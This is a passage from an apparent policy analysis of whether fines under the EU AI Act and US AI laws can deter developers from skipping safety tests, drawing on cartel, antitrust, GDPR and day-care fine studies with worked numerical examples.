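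A small office can still concentrate on a few important cases, and very few companies make frontier models. But if developers think the office will miss most breaches, a high ceiling on fines won't make up for that. If the chance of detection is 20% instead of 50%, the developer in the example faces an expected fine of at most $400 million even with a 10% ceiling, against a gain of $1 billion.

The Commission's record with large online platforms suggests that it can open cases quickly but takes much longer to finish them. It began proceedings against X within months of new rules taking effect in August 2023. None of its early cases led to a fine in the first year, and X's first fine, of €120 million, came in December 2025. Christoph believes the investigations made platforms take the rules more seriously even without fines. That is plausible, but he gives no measurements of how their behaviour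 changed.

Appeals add further delay. A rival confessed to the methionine cartel in May 1999, the Commission fined Degussa in July 2002, and the Court of Justice gave its final ruling in May 2008. An AI model could be obsolete long before such a case ended. Delay doesn't necessarily make a fine cheaper, though. SGL had three months to pay, after which it owed interest at the European Central Bank's rate plus 3.5 percentage points. But interest can't undo the harm a model does while its developer contests an order to change it.

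Courts may also cut the fine, as they did for Degussa, although the European Commission (2021) reported in a factsheet that they had upheld more than 90% of the value of its antitrust fines. That share could be high even if the courts reduced or overturned many smaller fines, as long as they upheld a few very large ones. The Commission also has decades of antitrust judgments to guide it, whereas the AI Office has none on the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, so the office's first fines may be more vulnerable on appeal.

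## When a known fine becomes a price

Critics of published fines say that companies treat them as a cost of doing business, much as a delivery firm treats parking tickets. Lawyers and economists usually describe this problem using the distinction in Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) between a price, which people pay for doing something the law permits, and a sanction, which they pay for doing something it forbids. A toll for driving into a city centre is a price, and a fine for driving through a red light is a sanction. A driver can pay the toll every day without doing anything wrong, but one who was fined every day for running red lights would soon lose their licence.

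### What changes at the legal line

Prices and sanctions affect behaviour differently. Suppose a developer can test a new model for up to ten weeks before releasing it. Each week of delay costs $5 million more than the last because rivals are catching up, so the first week costs $5 million, the second $10 million, and so on. If the government charges $32 million for each week of testing the developer leaves out, the developer will test for six weeks, since the sixth week costs $30 million and the seventh $35 million. If the charge rises to $42 million, the developer will test for eight weeks.

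Now suppose the law requires six weeks of testing and fines a developer $150 million for doing any less. Six weeks of delay cost $105 million, so the developer runs the tests. It would do the same if the penalty were $110 million or $300 million. Living Economics, an educational website that draws on Cooter's article, explains that a sanction makes a person's costs jump when they enter the forbidden zone, while a price does not. It concludes that the size of a penalty may matter less than choosing the right standard, since most people obey a reasonable rule backed by a reasonable sanction.

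But if the penalty falls below $105 million, the developer does no testing, because one week of testing would cost money and leave it owing the same fine. The same happens if the penalty stays at $150 million but the authority catches only half of offenders, because the expected penalty is then $75 million. A flat fine that is too low can therefore produce less testing than an openly declared price. The charge of $32 million a week would have produced six weeks of testing if the government always collected it.

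A price works well when officials can measure the harm but don't know how much care is worth taking. It also lets companies with high compliance costs pay instead of complying. AI safety is mostly the opposite case, because nobody can say how much harm a missing test does to the public, but officials can fairly easily say that a developer must report an accident or tell the truth about a model's dangers.

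The fines in the EU's AI Act and the three American state laws are written as sanctions, so a developer that pays one has still broken the law. In Europe, the AI Office can also order the developer to comply. But the maximum fine under the state laws is only $1 million, so those laws must depend mostly on developers obeying because it is the law, or because they fear something other than the fine.

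### The day-care experiment

The best-known evidence that a fine can weaken such motives comes from ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, recorded how often parents collected their children late between January and June 1998. The centres closed at four o'clock, and the parents' contract specified no consequence for coming late.

After four weeks, six centres chosen at random announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who were ten or more minutes late. The monthly fee was 1,400 shekels. The other four centres introduced no fine. At the start of the seventeenth week, the six centres dropped the fine without giving a reason. The averages below come from the figures for each centre.

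| Period | Late pickups per week, six centres with the fine | Late pickups per week, four centres without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4, before the fine | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| Weeks 5–16, during the fine | 16.4 | 9.2 |
| Weeks 17–20, after the fine | 18.7 | 8.3 |

Late pickups roughly doubled at the day-care centres that introduced a fine, and stayed high after the centres removed it. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right.

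The first explanation is that the fine gave parents information. Before the fine, a parent who was often late might have worried that the centre would eventually expel the child. When the centre introduced a small fine, parents concluded that this was the worst that could happen. They tested the limits over the next few weeks, found no further punishment, and kept coming late. Removing the fine didn't restore their fear of expulsion.

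The second explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Before it, parents may have seen a teacher who stayed late as doing them a favour, which they shouldn't abuse. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of the teacher's time as they liked. In a separate experiment, Gneezy and Rustichini paid people a flat fee to answer 50 IQ test questions and offered some of them a bonus for each correct answer. Those offered 0.10 shekels per correct answer did worse than those offered no bonus, which suggests that a very small payment can be worse than none.

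Later research has not always found the same effect. *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, by Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues, used an online survey to describe the day-care situation and ask people how they would behave. People expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and their moral view of lateness didn't shift as the second explanation would predict. But people may not behave at a real day-care centre the way they say they would in a survey.

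A real fine also worked in Asnières-sur-Seine, a town near Paris. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, found that late pickups at the town's 32 after-school centres fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 a month in 2013, the first year of the fine. Parents had helped design the scheme, and the town justified it by the trouble lateness caused staff, not by the money. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child in extreme cases. The fine applied at every centre, so there was no comparison group, and the study cannot show which feature of the scheme mattered most.

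Even so, the possibility of exclusion fits the first explanation for Haifa well. Parents in Asnières knew that something worse could follow the fine.

### From parents to companies

The explanation based on information seems to fit AI developers better than the one based on guilt. Before California passed SB 53, a developer that neglected safety couldn't know how the state would respond. Its managers may now infer from the published maximum of $1 million that the state doesn't consider such neglect very serious. They would be wrong to treat that amount as the most they could lose, because the developer could also be liable under tort law and the older statutes. The AI Act is closer to the Asnières scheme, because the AI Office can take a model off the market.

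A company's employees have views about what is right, even though the company itself doesn't feel embarrassed as a parent who is late to day care might. An engineer who objects to releasing an untested model may find it harder to win the argument if a manager can reply that the fine is only $1 million. A small fine could plausibly do harm in this way, though the day-care studies can't show how often it happens.

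The Haifa fine was also larger than the state penalties relative to income. Ten shekels was about 0.18% of an average monthly salary in Israel at the time. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, a $1 million penalty is 0.06% of a month's sales, or about 26 minutes' worth.

Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness. The parents were also sure that the centre would notice when they came late, whereas a developer may hope that nobody finds out about a missing test. The experiment is a good reason not to add a token fine where people already behave fairly well. None of the Haifa centres tried a fine larger than the offender's gain, so the experiment is a poor argument against one.

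### When customers pay the fine

A fine can also literally become part of a price, if a company that expects to pay it charges its customers more. Bageri and colleagues worked out how this happens when an authority bases a cartel's fine on its revenue. EU guidelines set the starting amount for a cartel at up to 30% of its sales in the affected market, and American guidelines suggest 20%.

Let R be the cartel's revenue, C its production costs, β the probability that the authority catches and fines it, and φ the share of revenue that the authority takes. The cartel's expected profit is then:

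R − C − βφR = (1 − βφ) × R − C

If β is 0.4 and φ is 0.3, the cartel expects to keep 88 cents of every dollar of sales but still pays all its production costs. It therefore sets the price it would choose without a fine if its unit costs were 1/(1 − βφ) times as high, which here is 1/0.88, or about 1.14.

How much of this reaches customers depends on how they react to prices. If a 1% price rise reduces sales by the same percentage at every price level, the cartel charges a fixed multiple of its unit cost, so its price also rises by about 14%. Bageri and colleagues also simulated demand that falls in a straight line as the price rises. In that case, the cartel's price rises by only about 3%, from 65 to 67, but customers still lose 11% of the benefit they would have had at the ordinary monopoly price.

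The fine has this effect only on cartels it fails to deter. A somewhat higher fine can therefore make customers worse off, while a much higher one ends the cartel. A fine based on profit would avoid the problem, because taking a fixed share of the cartel's profit doesn't change which price is most profitable.

For AI developers, the effect on prices is probably small. If a developer had a 50% chance of paying the full 3% of turnover under Article 101 of the AI Act, it would multiply its prices by 1/(1 − 0.015) to cover the expected fine, an increase of about 1.5%. Even that estimate assumes that the Commission would routinely impose the maximum and that the developer would plan for it.

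### Equal gains, unequal fines

Bageri and colleagues compared revenue with profit at several companies that the European Commission had fined for taking part in cartels. Nippon Electric Glass, which made glass for television tubes, had $5.80 of revenue for every dollar of profit. ExxonMobil had about $12, the rubber maker Unipetrol had $91.70, and Panasonic, which had joined a refrigerator compressor cartel, had $117.40.

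Suppose Nippon Electric Glass and Panasonic each made $100 million in illegal profit, and the revenue behind it followed the same ratios of revenue to profit. A fine of 10% of that revenue would cost Nippon Electric Glass $58 million and Panasonic $1.17 billion, about 20 times as much. This is a rough illustration, because the ratios are for each company's whole business, not its cartel. But it shows how much a company's fine can depend on its place in the supply chain. A company that buys expensive parts and resells them at a thin margin has high revenue relative to its profit.

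In a column on VoxEU, the same economists warn that diversified companies might split up their business to reduce their liability, because a turnover cap exposes them to larger fines than specialists face. In their longer paper, they doubt that this happens often and hope that companies choose their markets for better reasons.

Their research is about cartels, but the arithmetic can be applied to AI. In the table below, five invented developers each gain $1 billion by skipping the same safety test. The maximum fine is Article 101's 3% or €15 million, counting one euro as one dollar.

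| Invented developer | Turnover | Maximum fine | Fine as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a high valuation and few sales | $100 million | $15 million | 1.5% |
| Developer that gives its models away and sells support | $600 million | $18 million | 1.8% |
| Developer with low running costs | $2 billion | $60 million | 6% |
| Developer that spends most of its revenue on computing | $20 billion | $600 million | 60% |
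| Diversified technology group | $400 billion | $12 billion | 1,200% |

If investors value the start-up at $50 billion and an early launch raises that by 2%, its owners gain $1 billion before the company has sold much. A regulator that reads only the company's accounts may still think it is small, and its revenue would be too low for it to count as a large frontier developer under the American state laws.

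The second company publishes its model's weights, which anyone can download and run. Millions of people might use the model without paying the developer, so turnover is a poor measure of how widely a dangerous fault could spread. The developer may still gain from the release in ways its sales figures would not show, for instance by weakening a rival that charges for a similar model.

The next two developers show the problem Bageri and colleagues found in cartels. Suppose each makes $1 billion in profit, all of it from launching without the test. The first keeps half of every dollar of sales as profit and the second keeps only five cents, so the second needs ten times the revenue to earn the same profit, and its maximum fine is ten times as high. That fine is higher because the developer's revenue is higher, not because the danger or the gain is greater, and it is still less than the $1 billion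 profit.

The Commission can deter only the technology group with a fine within the cap. Google is the closest real example, since its parent company, Alphabet, also has a very large advertising business. OpenAI and Anthropic depend much more on selling access to their models, which take a lot of computing to run, so they are closer to the fourth row. Every extra $10 billion in turnover raises the European maximum by $300 million but doesn't change the American state maximums.

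### Linking the fine to the gain

One fix is to cap fines at twice the gain or twice the loss, as American law does for cartels, instead of at a share of turnover. All five developers in the table would then face a maximum fine of at least $2 billion.

A fine of twice the gain deters only if the authority catches more than half of offenders. If it catches one in five, the expected cost of a $2 billion fine is $400 million, which is less than the $1 billion gained by skipping the test. A fine of twice the loss can still deter when a breach does great damage. If skipping the test led to $5 billion of harm, the maximum fine would be $10 billion and the expected fine $2 billion. But this alternative doesn't help if the breach happens to cause no harm.

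The authority would also have to estimate the developer's gain. Bageri and colleagues point out that economists regularly do this for cartels when courts assess damages. They can compare prices during the cartel with prices before or after it. To estimate the gain from skipping a safety test, they would have to work out when the developer would otherwise have launched and how many customers it would have lost by waiting. The company's own forecasts might help, if officials could get them. This seems harder than the cartel calculation, but even a cautious estimate would be a better basis for a fine than sales of unrelated products.

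A government may also hesitate to use a high maximum fine. According to the VoxEU column, for example, governments consider banks so important for financial stability that they avoid fining them heavily enough to change their behaviour. A government that relied on one developer's models for defence or public services might be equally reluctant to fine that developer heavily.

### Charging by the day

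Several bills in the US Congress would use daily fines. In September 2026, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would create a safety board that could set enforceable standards. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that the bill proposes penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. As of early October, the Senate had not scheduled a committee vote.

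A year-long violation could cost up to $91 million under this bill, far more than the $1 million maximum in California. But a model that brings in $10 billion a year earns about $27 million a day, so the daily fine would be less than 1% of that. At that rate, a developer would have to stay in violation for almost 11 years before the fines reached $1 billion.

Warner had introduced a separate bill in July that would require developers to register frontier models and give the National Security Agency the models' weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the penalty at $100,000 or more for each day an unregistered model remains available. The bill's text (U.S. Senate, 2026) defines a frontier model by whether it performs well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public safety, so the bill could cover a start-up with few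 sales or a developer that gives its models away.

The minimum rate of $100,000 a day would be very cheap, however. If a developer released a model on the day it handed over the weights, and the fines stopped after 21 days, it would have paid $2.1 million for a three-week head start. The government could ask for more than the minimum, so a developer would be unwise to count on paying so little.

An important advantage of daily fines is that the chance of detection is close to 100% once an authority has found a breach and ordered the developer to fix it. The fine then only has to exceed what the developer gains from each further day of delay. The AI Act's periodic penalties for AI systems work this way and can reach 5% of average daily turnover. For a developer with $20 billion in annual sales, that is about $2.7 million a day, 11 times the maximum for one violation in the Schatz–Warner bill.

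A daily fine that starts only after an order does not take away profits the developer has already made. It also suits a continuing breach, such as selling an unregistered model, better than a single false statement to a regulator. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would combine steep daily fines with a condition that developers comply before they deploy a model. This condition makes the fine more like a sanction in Cooter's sense, because the developer has no right to release the model and pay for it later.

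### Repeat breaches and the meaning of "one violation"

A fine that rises with each violation is more clearly a penalty than a price, since a shop has no reason to charge customers more for something because they have bought it before. In New York and Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. If the maximum kept tripling, it would reach about $2.2 billion for the eighth violation, enough to deter a developer that stood to gain $1 billion and had a 50% chance of being caught.

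Such a schedule would still be predictable, and a company that made one honest mistake would pay little. It would work best for small, frequent breaches such as late reports. It would do much less to deter a developer that planned to skip one important test, since the first fine would be only $1 million. If that test would have prevented a catastrophe, the higher fines for later violations would come too late.

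Uncertainty about how to count violations is greatest for long breaches. With a maximum fine of $1 million per violation, a developer that left a serious accident unreported for 90 days could owe $1 million if the whole delay counts as one violation, or $90 million if each day counts separately. Under the Schatz–Warner formula, one violation lasting 90 days could cost up to $22.5 million.

The draft federal Great American AI Act would also set a fine of $1 million per violation, including for failing to report a hazard that an independent auditor found, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft would restrict state laws on AI model development for three years. If Congress passed it, the federal definition of a violation could therefore matter more than California's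 or New York's.

Legislators could resolve the question by stating that each day and each model counts as a separate violation. At $1 million a day for each model, a developer that sold two untested models for a year could then owe up to $730 million, and it could calculate this in advance. If the law leaves the count open, a prosecutor can threaten a large total and settle for a small one. That may help in negotiations, but a developer with good lawyers can also argue that a year of sales was a single violation.

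## What cartel and antitrust fines have deterred

Competition authorities have fined companies heavily for decades, but economists disagree sharply about whether those fines made cartels unprofitable. In *Fines against Hard Core Cartels in Europe*, Combe and Monnier studied 64 European Commission decisions from 1975 to 2009 and found that only one fine met their standard for deterrence. In *The Determination of Optimal Fines in Cartel Cases*, Allain, Boyer and colleagues (2011) re-examined the same 64 cartels and concluded that at least 56% of the fines were high enough to deter.

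### How the Commission calculates a fine

The Commission has used the same basic method to set fines since 2006. *Do European fines deter price fixing?*, a VoxEU column on a 2013 study by the think tank Bruegel, explains the main steps. Officials take up to 30% of the company's European sales of the cartelised product in the cartel's last business year and multiply that by the cartel's length in years. They then add an "entry fee" of 15% to 25% of one year's sales, so that even a short cartel costs something. They can raise or lower the result for factors such as repeat offending, but the fine can't exceed 10% of the company's total turnover.

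Suppose a company belonged to a cartel for five years, sold €1 billion of the product a year, and has a total turnover of €4 billion. Suppose also that the Commission uses 20% for both percentages.

| Step | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Sales and duration | 20% × €1 billion × 5 years | €1 billion |
| Entry fee | 20% × €1 billion | €200 million |
| Fine before the cap | | €1.2 billion |
| Cap | 10% × €4 billion | €400 million |

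The cap removes two thirds of the fine. It also means that the cartel's last four years add nothing to the fine, because after one year this company would already owe the maximum, €200 million for its sales and €200 million as an entry fee. A company with the same sales and a turnover of €12 billion would pay the full €1.2 billion. *Are Cartel Fines Optimal?* (Allain, Boyer and colleagues, 2013) reports that the cap limited fines in four of the 13 largest cartel cases of the preceding years.

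### Estimating the gain and the chance of detection

To judge whether a fine deters, economists need to know how far the cartel raised prices. Connor and Lande's *How High Do Cartels Raise Prices?* collects estimates from economic studies and from the final verdicts of American courts. The average overcharge was 49% in the studies and 31% in the verdicts, but a few extreme cases pulled these averages up, and the medians were 25% and 22%. American sentencing guidelines assume an overcharge of 10%. Boyer and Kotchoni later corrected a larger version of the data for estimation errors and for journals' tendency to publish striking results, which lowered the average to 17.5% and the median to 14.1%.

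The chance of detection is harder to estimate because nobody can count the cartels that authorities never find. Bryant and Eckard studied American price-fixing cases from 1961 to 1988 and estimated that a cartel had at most a 13% to 17% chance of being discovered in any one year. Their method covers only cartels authorities eventually caught, so the figure for all cartels is probably lower. Stelmokaitis (2026), in *Can Competition Fines Deter Infringers?*, found that later authors mostly use about 15%, with a range of 10% to 33%. In a literature review cited by the American Antitrust Institute (2014), Connor and Lande arrived at 20% to 24%.

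These percentages mean very different things depending on whether they cover one year or the cartel's full duration. Suppose the cartel in the example adds €100 million a year to the company's profit for five years, or €500 million in total.

| Chance of detection | Calculation | Fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Certain | 5 × €100 million | €500 million |
| 15% a year, and the company decides each year whether to stay | €100 million ÷ 0.15 | €667 million |
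| 15% a year, and the company commits itself for five years | €500 million ÷ 0.556 | €899 million |
| 15% over the cartel's whole life | €500 million ÷ 0.15 | €3.33 billion |

The uncapped fine of €1.2 billion passes the first three tests but fails the fourth. The capped fine of €400 million fails all four, so this company would still profit even if it knew from the start that the Commission would catch it.

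Wouter Wils, a Commission official who writes on competition law, is often cited for estimating that a fine would have to be about 150% of a year's affected sales to deter a cartel. That figure follows if the cartel raises prices by 10%, turns half the increase into extra profit, lasts five years and has a one-in-six chance of detection (5% × 5 × 6 = 150%). If the whole price rise became profit, the fine would have to be 300% of sales.

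### One decision or many

Combe and Monnier's standard was the cartel's total profit divided by its chance of detection in a single year, as in the last row of the table. Allain and colleagues objected that this compares many years of profit with one year of risk. A cartel with a 15% chance of detection each year has a 56% chance of being found within five years.

In Allain and colleagues' model, cartel members decide every year whether to continue. Past profits don't affect that decision, so a company leaves if the fine is more than the coming year's extra profit divided by the annual chance of detection. For a cartel that lasts seven years, close to the average in Combe and Monnier's sample, this change alone cuts the required fine by a factor of seven. Allain and colleagues also used lower overcharges than Combe and Monnier, who had assumed 20% for most national cartels and 30% for most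 international ones.

In their 2013 paper, Allain and colleagues applied the model to 121 fines on individual companies from 2005 to 2010. About 30% to 80% of the fines were high enough to deter, depending on the assumptions. With a 15% annual chance of detection and customers who moderately reduce their purchases when prices rise, 63% of the fines deter if the overcharge is 13%, but only 44% do if it is 20%. With a 20% overcharge and a 10% chance of detection, the share drops to 33%. In the first version of the paper, Allain and colleagues wrote that "a majority" of recent fines met the objective of deterrence. In the abstract of the journal version, *Are cartel fines optimal?*, they changed this to "a significant number of cases".

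Bruegel's study examined whether companies would have profited even if they had been certain to be caught, which avoided the argument over detection. It covered the 63 company fines for which it had enough information. With a 15% overcharge, the fine was smaller than the extra profit in 43% of cases, and with a 30% overcharge, in 81%.

For the United States, Connor and Lande (2019), in *Does Crime Pay?*, concluded that the great majority of cartel members profit even after paying all penalties, including damages to customers. They estimated that American sanctions were 9% to 21% of the optimal level and recommended multiplying them by five. If the true figure is 9%, a fivefold increase would still leave sanctions at less than half of what they consider optimal.

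| Estimate | What it covers | Assumed overcharge | Assumed chance of detection | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wils | A typical five-year cartel | 10%, half of it profit | One in six | Fine of 150% of a year's sales needed |
| Combe and Monnier | 64 EU cartels, 1975–2009 | Mostly 20% or 30% | 15% a year, set against all years' profit | One fine in 64 deters |
| Allain and colleagues | 121 EU fines, 2005–2010 | 5% to 30% | Mostly 15% a year, set against one year's profit | About 30% to 80% deter |
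| Bruegel | 63 EU fines, 2001–2012 | 15% or 30% | Certain | 43% to 81% are below the extra profit |
| Connor and Lande | American sanctions, including damages | Median of 22% to 25% in their earlier survey | 20% to 24% in their review | 9% to 21% of the optimal level |

Allain and colleagues seem right that an annual chance of detection shouldn't be compared with a lifetime of profit. But their results are probably too favourable to the Commission. They used fines before reductions for cooperation, but many companies paid less. They also assume that a company is safe from fines once it leaves a cartel, when the Commission can still fine it for several years. This continued liability makes joining a cartel riskier, but it also gives existing members less reason to leave.

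The model also holds the fine constant, while the Commission's fine grows with each year in the cartel. In the example, the uncapped fine would be €400 million after one year, €600 million after two and €800 million after three. At a 15% chance of detection, the expected fine is €60 million in the first year, €90 million in the second and €120 million in the third. A company that gains €100 million a year would therefore join the cartel and leave after two years. Under the cap, the expected fine stays at €60 million, so the company has no reason to leave.

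### What companies did

These estimates describe what a well-informed company should do. Evidence of what companies did is scarcer, because a cartel that a fine prevents leaves no record. Stelmokaitis describes an indirect test by Bos and colleagues, who compared illegal cartels with cartels from times and places where the law allowed them. The illegal cartels were less likely to have very small or very large overcharges. A small overcharge may not be worth the risk of a fine, and a large one may attract investigators. This is fairly good evidence that companies respond to enforcement, though such a comparison includes only the illegal cartels that were discovered, which may differ from those that stayed hidden.

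Companies caught in cartels appear to lose much more in market value than they pay in fines. Aguzzoni, Langus and Motta found that the Commission's actions reduced the market value of European cartel members by about 3% to 4.5%, and that the fines explained no more than 8.9% of that loss. They thought most of the rest came from the loss of cartel profits. If so, that part shouldn't count as a punishment, since it only puts a company back where it would have been had it obeyed the law. In a study of Dutch companies, van den Broek and colleagues attributed 12% of the loss to fines, 40% to the end of cartel profits and 48% to damaged reputation.

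Delay also weakens deterrence. At the time of Bruegel's study, the Commission took four to six years to finish a cartel case. Cartels also went unnoticed for years before that, so a company could expect its punishment 10 to 20 years after it decided to break the law. Bruegel estimated that halving the length of investigations would raise the value of the expected fine by only about 10%, since most of the delay comes before the investigation starts.

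Appeals add time but save companies little money. Companies appealed against 57% of the Commission's antitrust decisions from 2010 to 2019, down from 79% in the previous decade. Courts reduced the fine in about a third of 339 appeal judgments between 2005 and early 2017, by an average of just over €3 million.

Stelmokaitis notes that mid-level employees often break competition law without knowing the rules or the possible penalties. He cites Moncuit's argument that changing what managers believe may deter more than raising fines. For example, an authority could publicise how it uncovered a cartel so that managers elsewhere expect it to find theirs. Publicity is cheaper than hiring investigators, but it will stop working if managers notice that few cases follow.

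### Counting repeat offenders

If fines deter the companies that pay them, few of those companies should offend again. Under its 2006 guidelines, the European Commission can raise a fine by up to 100% for each earlier infringement. Cento Veljanovski found that from 2010 to 2019 the Commission fined only seven of 272 companies (2.6%) as repeat offenders. It added 50% to six of those fines and 60% to the seventh.

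The number is low partly because Veljanovski counts a company only if it started a new cartel after a previous conviction. The law firm Hausfeld's *99 antitrust problems* says data suggest that companies often take part in several cartels across many industries. Both can be true, as with SGL Carbon, which belonged to several cartels that had all begun before the European Commission first fined it. It is a repeat offender by number of cartels, but not by Veljanovski's definition. How to define a repeat offender was still in dispute in January 2026, when Antitrust Chronicle published *Recidivism*, an issue on the subject.

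The narrow definition is the better test of whether a fine changed the behavior of the company that paid it. But a low rate of reoffending doesn't show that fines deter other companies from offending for the first time. The low rate may also have little to do with the fine, because cartel members who have informed on each other are unlikely to trust each other again.

The same question could arise under the New York and Illinois AI laws, which triple the maximum fine after a first violation. If a developer breaks the law twice before the state takes it to court, a judge may have to decide whether the second breach counts as a later violation.

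### Penalties for managers

A manager who starts a cartel can expect to have changed jobs or retired by the time the European Commission fines the company. This supports Ginsburg and Wright's view that penalties should also reach the people responsible. The Commission can fine only companies, while American courts can also send managers to prison. Marvão and Spagnolo's *Should Price Fixers Finally Go to Prison?* examines whether the EU should also imprison managers.

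Prison has one clear advantage over a personal fine, because a company that profits from a cartel can repay a manager's fine through a bonus but can't serve a prison sentence for them. The American record is still not very encouraging. The United States already imprisons price-fixers, yet Connor and Lande consider cartels profitable there.

Personal penalties work best when it is easy to say who did wrong. A sales director who meets competitors to fix prices does so deliberately. But a decision to release an AI model may involve dozens of people, some of whom may honestly believe that the tests were adequate. A personal penalty would be easier to justify for an executive who signs a false safety report. The main penalties in the current AI laws fall on the developer.

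### Google's fines

Google has paid some of the world's largest antitrust fines, all for abusing its market power rather than for joining a cartel. Its September 2025 fine made up roughly three quarters of the $4.5 billion in antitrust fines that the Commission imposed that year, based on the total in A&O Shearman's *Global antitrust enforcement report* (2026).

| Case | Fine | What Google changed |
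|---|---|---|
| Shopping searches, 2017 | €2.42 billion | It let rival price-comparison services bid for places in its shopping results |
| Android phones, 2018 | €4.34 billion; a court cut it to €4.125 billion in 2022 | It licensed its apps separately and offered users a choice of search engines |
| Search advertising on other websites, 2019 | €1.49 billion; a court annulled it in 2024 | It had dropped the disputed contract terms in 2016 |
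| Advertising technology, 2025 | €2.95 billion | It offered to change its products but not to sell any of the business |

Google changed its conduct, but the fines may not be the reason. In the shopping case, the Commission also ordered Google to stop within 90 days or pay up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each further day. In the 2019 case, Google dropped the contract terms a few months after receiving formal charges, more than two years before the fine.

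The fines seem to have done less to change practices that the Commission hadn't yet challenged. It found that Google's abuses in advertising technology began by 2014 and were still going on in 2025, eight years after the first fine. In March 2025 it also reached the preliminary view, under a newer law on digital markets, that Google was still favouring its own services in search results. The 2025 fine was about 1% of the 2024 sales of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which totalled $350 billion. Nobody can say how Google would have behaved without fines, but fines of several billion euros evidently didn't make it abandon a profitable practice before officials ordered it to.

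### Fines and damages for the same cartel

A cartel's customers can sue for what they overpaid, on top of any fine. In the EU they can recover only their loss with interest. In the United States they can claim three times their loss, known as treble damages, plus legal fees. Treble damages alone would cover the full harm cartels cause if one in three cartels paid them. At Connor and Lande's detection rate of 20% to 24%, damages would have to be between four and five times the loss, even if every customer of a detected cartel sued and won.

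Suppose customers in the earlier example lost the same €500 million that the company gained. American guidelines would start from a fine of 20% of the affected sales, or €1 billion, and treble damages would add €1.5 billion. The total is five times the gain, so it deters if the chance of paying it is above 20%. In the EU, the company would owe the capped fine of €400 million plus €500 million in damages, so the chance would have to be above 56%.

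Few cartels pay such amounts in full. According to the American Antitrust Institute (2013), almost every private antitrust suit in the United States ends before a court sets damages. Jean-François Laborde found 299 cartel damages actions in 30 European countries by the end of 2020. Courts had awarded money in 58, established liability without yet setting an amount in 93, and dismissed 134. On average, the first judgment came almost 13 years after the purchase. If one in five claims succeeded in full, the company in the example would expect to pay €100 million in damages once the Commission caught it. The damages and the fine together would equal its gain, so it could expect to profit from the cartel unless it was certain to be caught.

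European customers also depend heavily on the Commission when they sue. Only about 2% of the actions in Laborde's survey went ahead without an authority's decision to rely on. An AI developer's victims could also use a regulator's findings, but they would have much less to support their claims if the AI Office closed the case by accepting commitments.

A fixed multiplier would be simpler for AI cases than asking a jury to estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but it would be far too small for Weil's purpose. In his clinical-trial example, treble damages would come to $30 million, while the uncompensated risk would be $2 billion.

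### From cartels to AI developers

Under the yearly model, the AI Act's cap could deter some continuing breaches. A developer with $20 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of about $600 million. If the chance of detection is 15% a year, a fine of that size is enough to deter a breach that saves the developer up to $90 million a year, such as not employing staff to monitor its models for serious incidents. Under the same assumptions, a $1 million state fine deters a breach worth up to $150,000 a year, less than the cost of one engineer. The yearly model doesn't apply to a test that a developer skips once to launch early, because the developer gets the whole gain before it has another decision to make.

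The Commission's method would be hard to apply to AI. A cartel's sales are a rough guide to both its profit and the harm to its customers, so 20% of sales for each year is a sensible starting point for a fine. An AI company's sales are a poor guide to what it gained by hiding a test result, or how many people it put at risk. Economists also have more than a thousand estimates of cartel overcharges, but nothing similar for missing safety tests. Even with that many estimates, they disagree about whether the typical overcharge is 14% or 25%.

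Cartels are also easier to expose in one important respect, because any member can report the others in return for a lower fine or none, as Morgan Crucible did to SGL. A developer that hides a dangerous result has no partner who could report it.

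## What data-protection fines have deterred

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, is the closest precedent for the AI Act's fines. Both laws set maximum fines as a percentage of worldwide turnover, and the largest GDPR fines have all gone to technology companies. Authorities had imposed €7.1 billion in GDPR fines by January 2026, including €1.2 billion in 2025, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*, which draws on a yearly survey by the law firm DLA Piper.

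### From a ceiling to a figure

The GDPR caps fines for breaches such as poor data security at €10 million or 2% of yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For more fundamental breaches, such as using people's data without a legal basis, the cap is €20 million or 4%.

National authorities used to have little common guidance on where to set a fine below these maximums. In 2023 the European Data Protection Board, which brings these authorities together, published a five-step method in its *Guidelines 04/2022 on the calculation of administrative fines under the GDPR*. The most important step is to rate how serious the violation was. The calculation then starts at up to 10% of the legal maximum for a low rating, 10% to 20% for a medium rating, and 20% to 100% for a high rating.

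Suppose a developer with a turnover of €20 billion gained €500 million by training a model on its users' private conversations without a legal basis. The percentages the authority chooses below are invented, but the guidelines allow all of them.

| Step | What the authority decides | Fine so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify the conduct | The breaches are closely linked, so a single maximum covers them all | |
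| 2. Choose a starting amount | The maximum is 4% of turnover, or €800 million. The breach is highly serious, and the authority starts at 40% of the maximum | €320 million |
| 3. Adjust for the company's behaviour | The developer has broken the same rule before, so the authority adds 25% | €400 million |
| 4. Check the legal maximum | The fine is below €800 million | €400 million |
| 5. Check that the fine is effective, proportionate and dissuasive | The fine is less than the developer gained, so the authority adds 50% | €600 million |

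Another authority could follow the same steps and start at €160 million or €800 million. A medium rating would narrow the starting range to between €80 million and €160 million, almost as narrow as a range in a fine schedule. The method is therefore least predictable for the most serious breaches. If the developer had a 50% chance of getting caught, even €800 million wouldn't deter it.

Companies with a turnover below €500 million get a further reduction. In one of the Board's examples, a social media company with a turnover of €200 million sells sensitive data about its users. The authority chooses €10 million based on how serious the violation is, then cuts it to €4 million because of the company's size.

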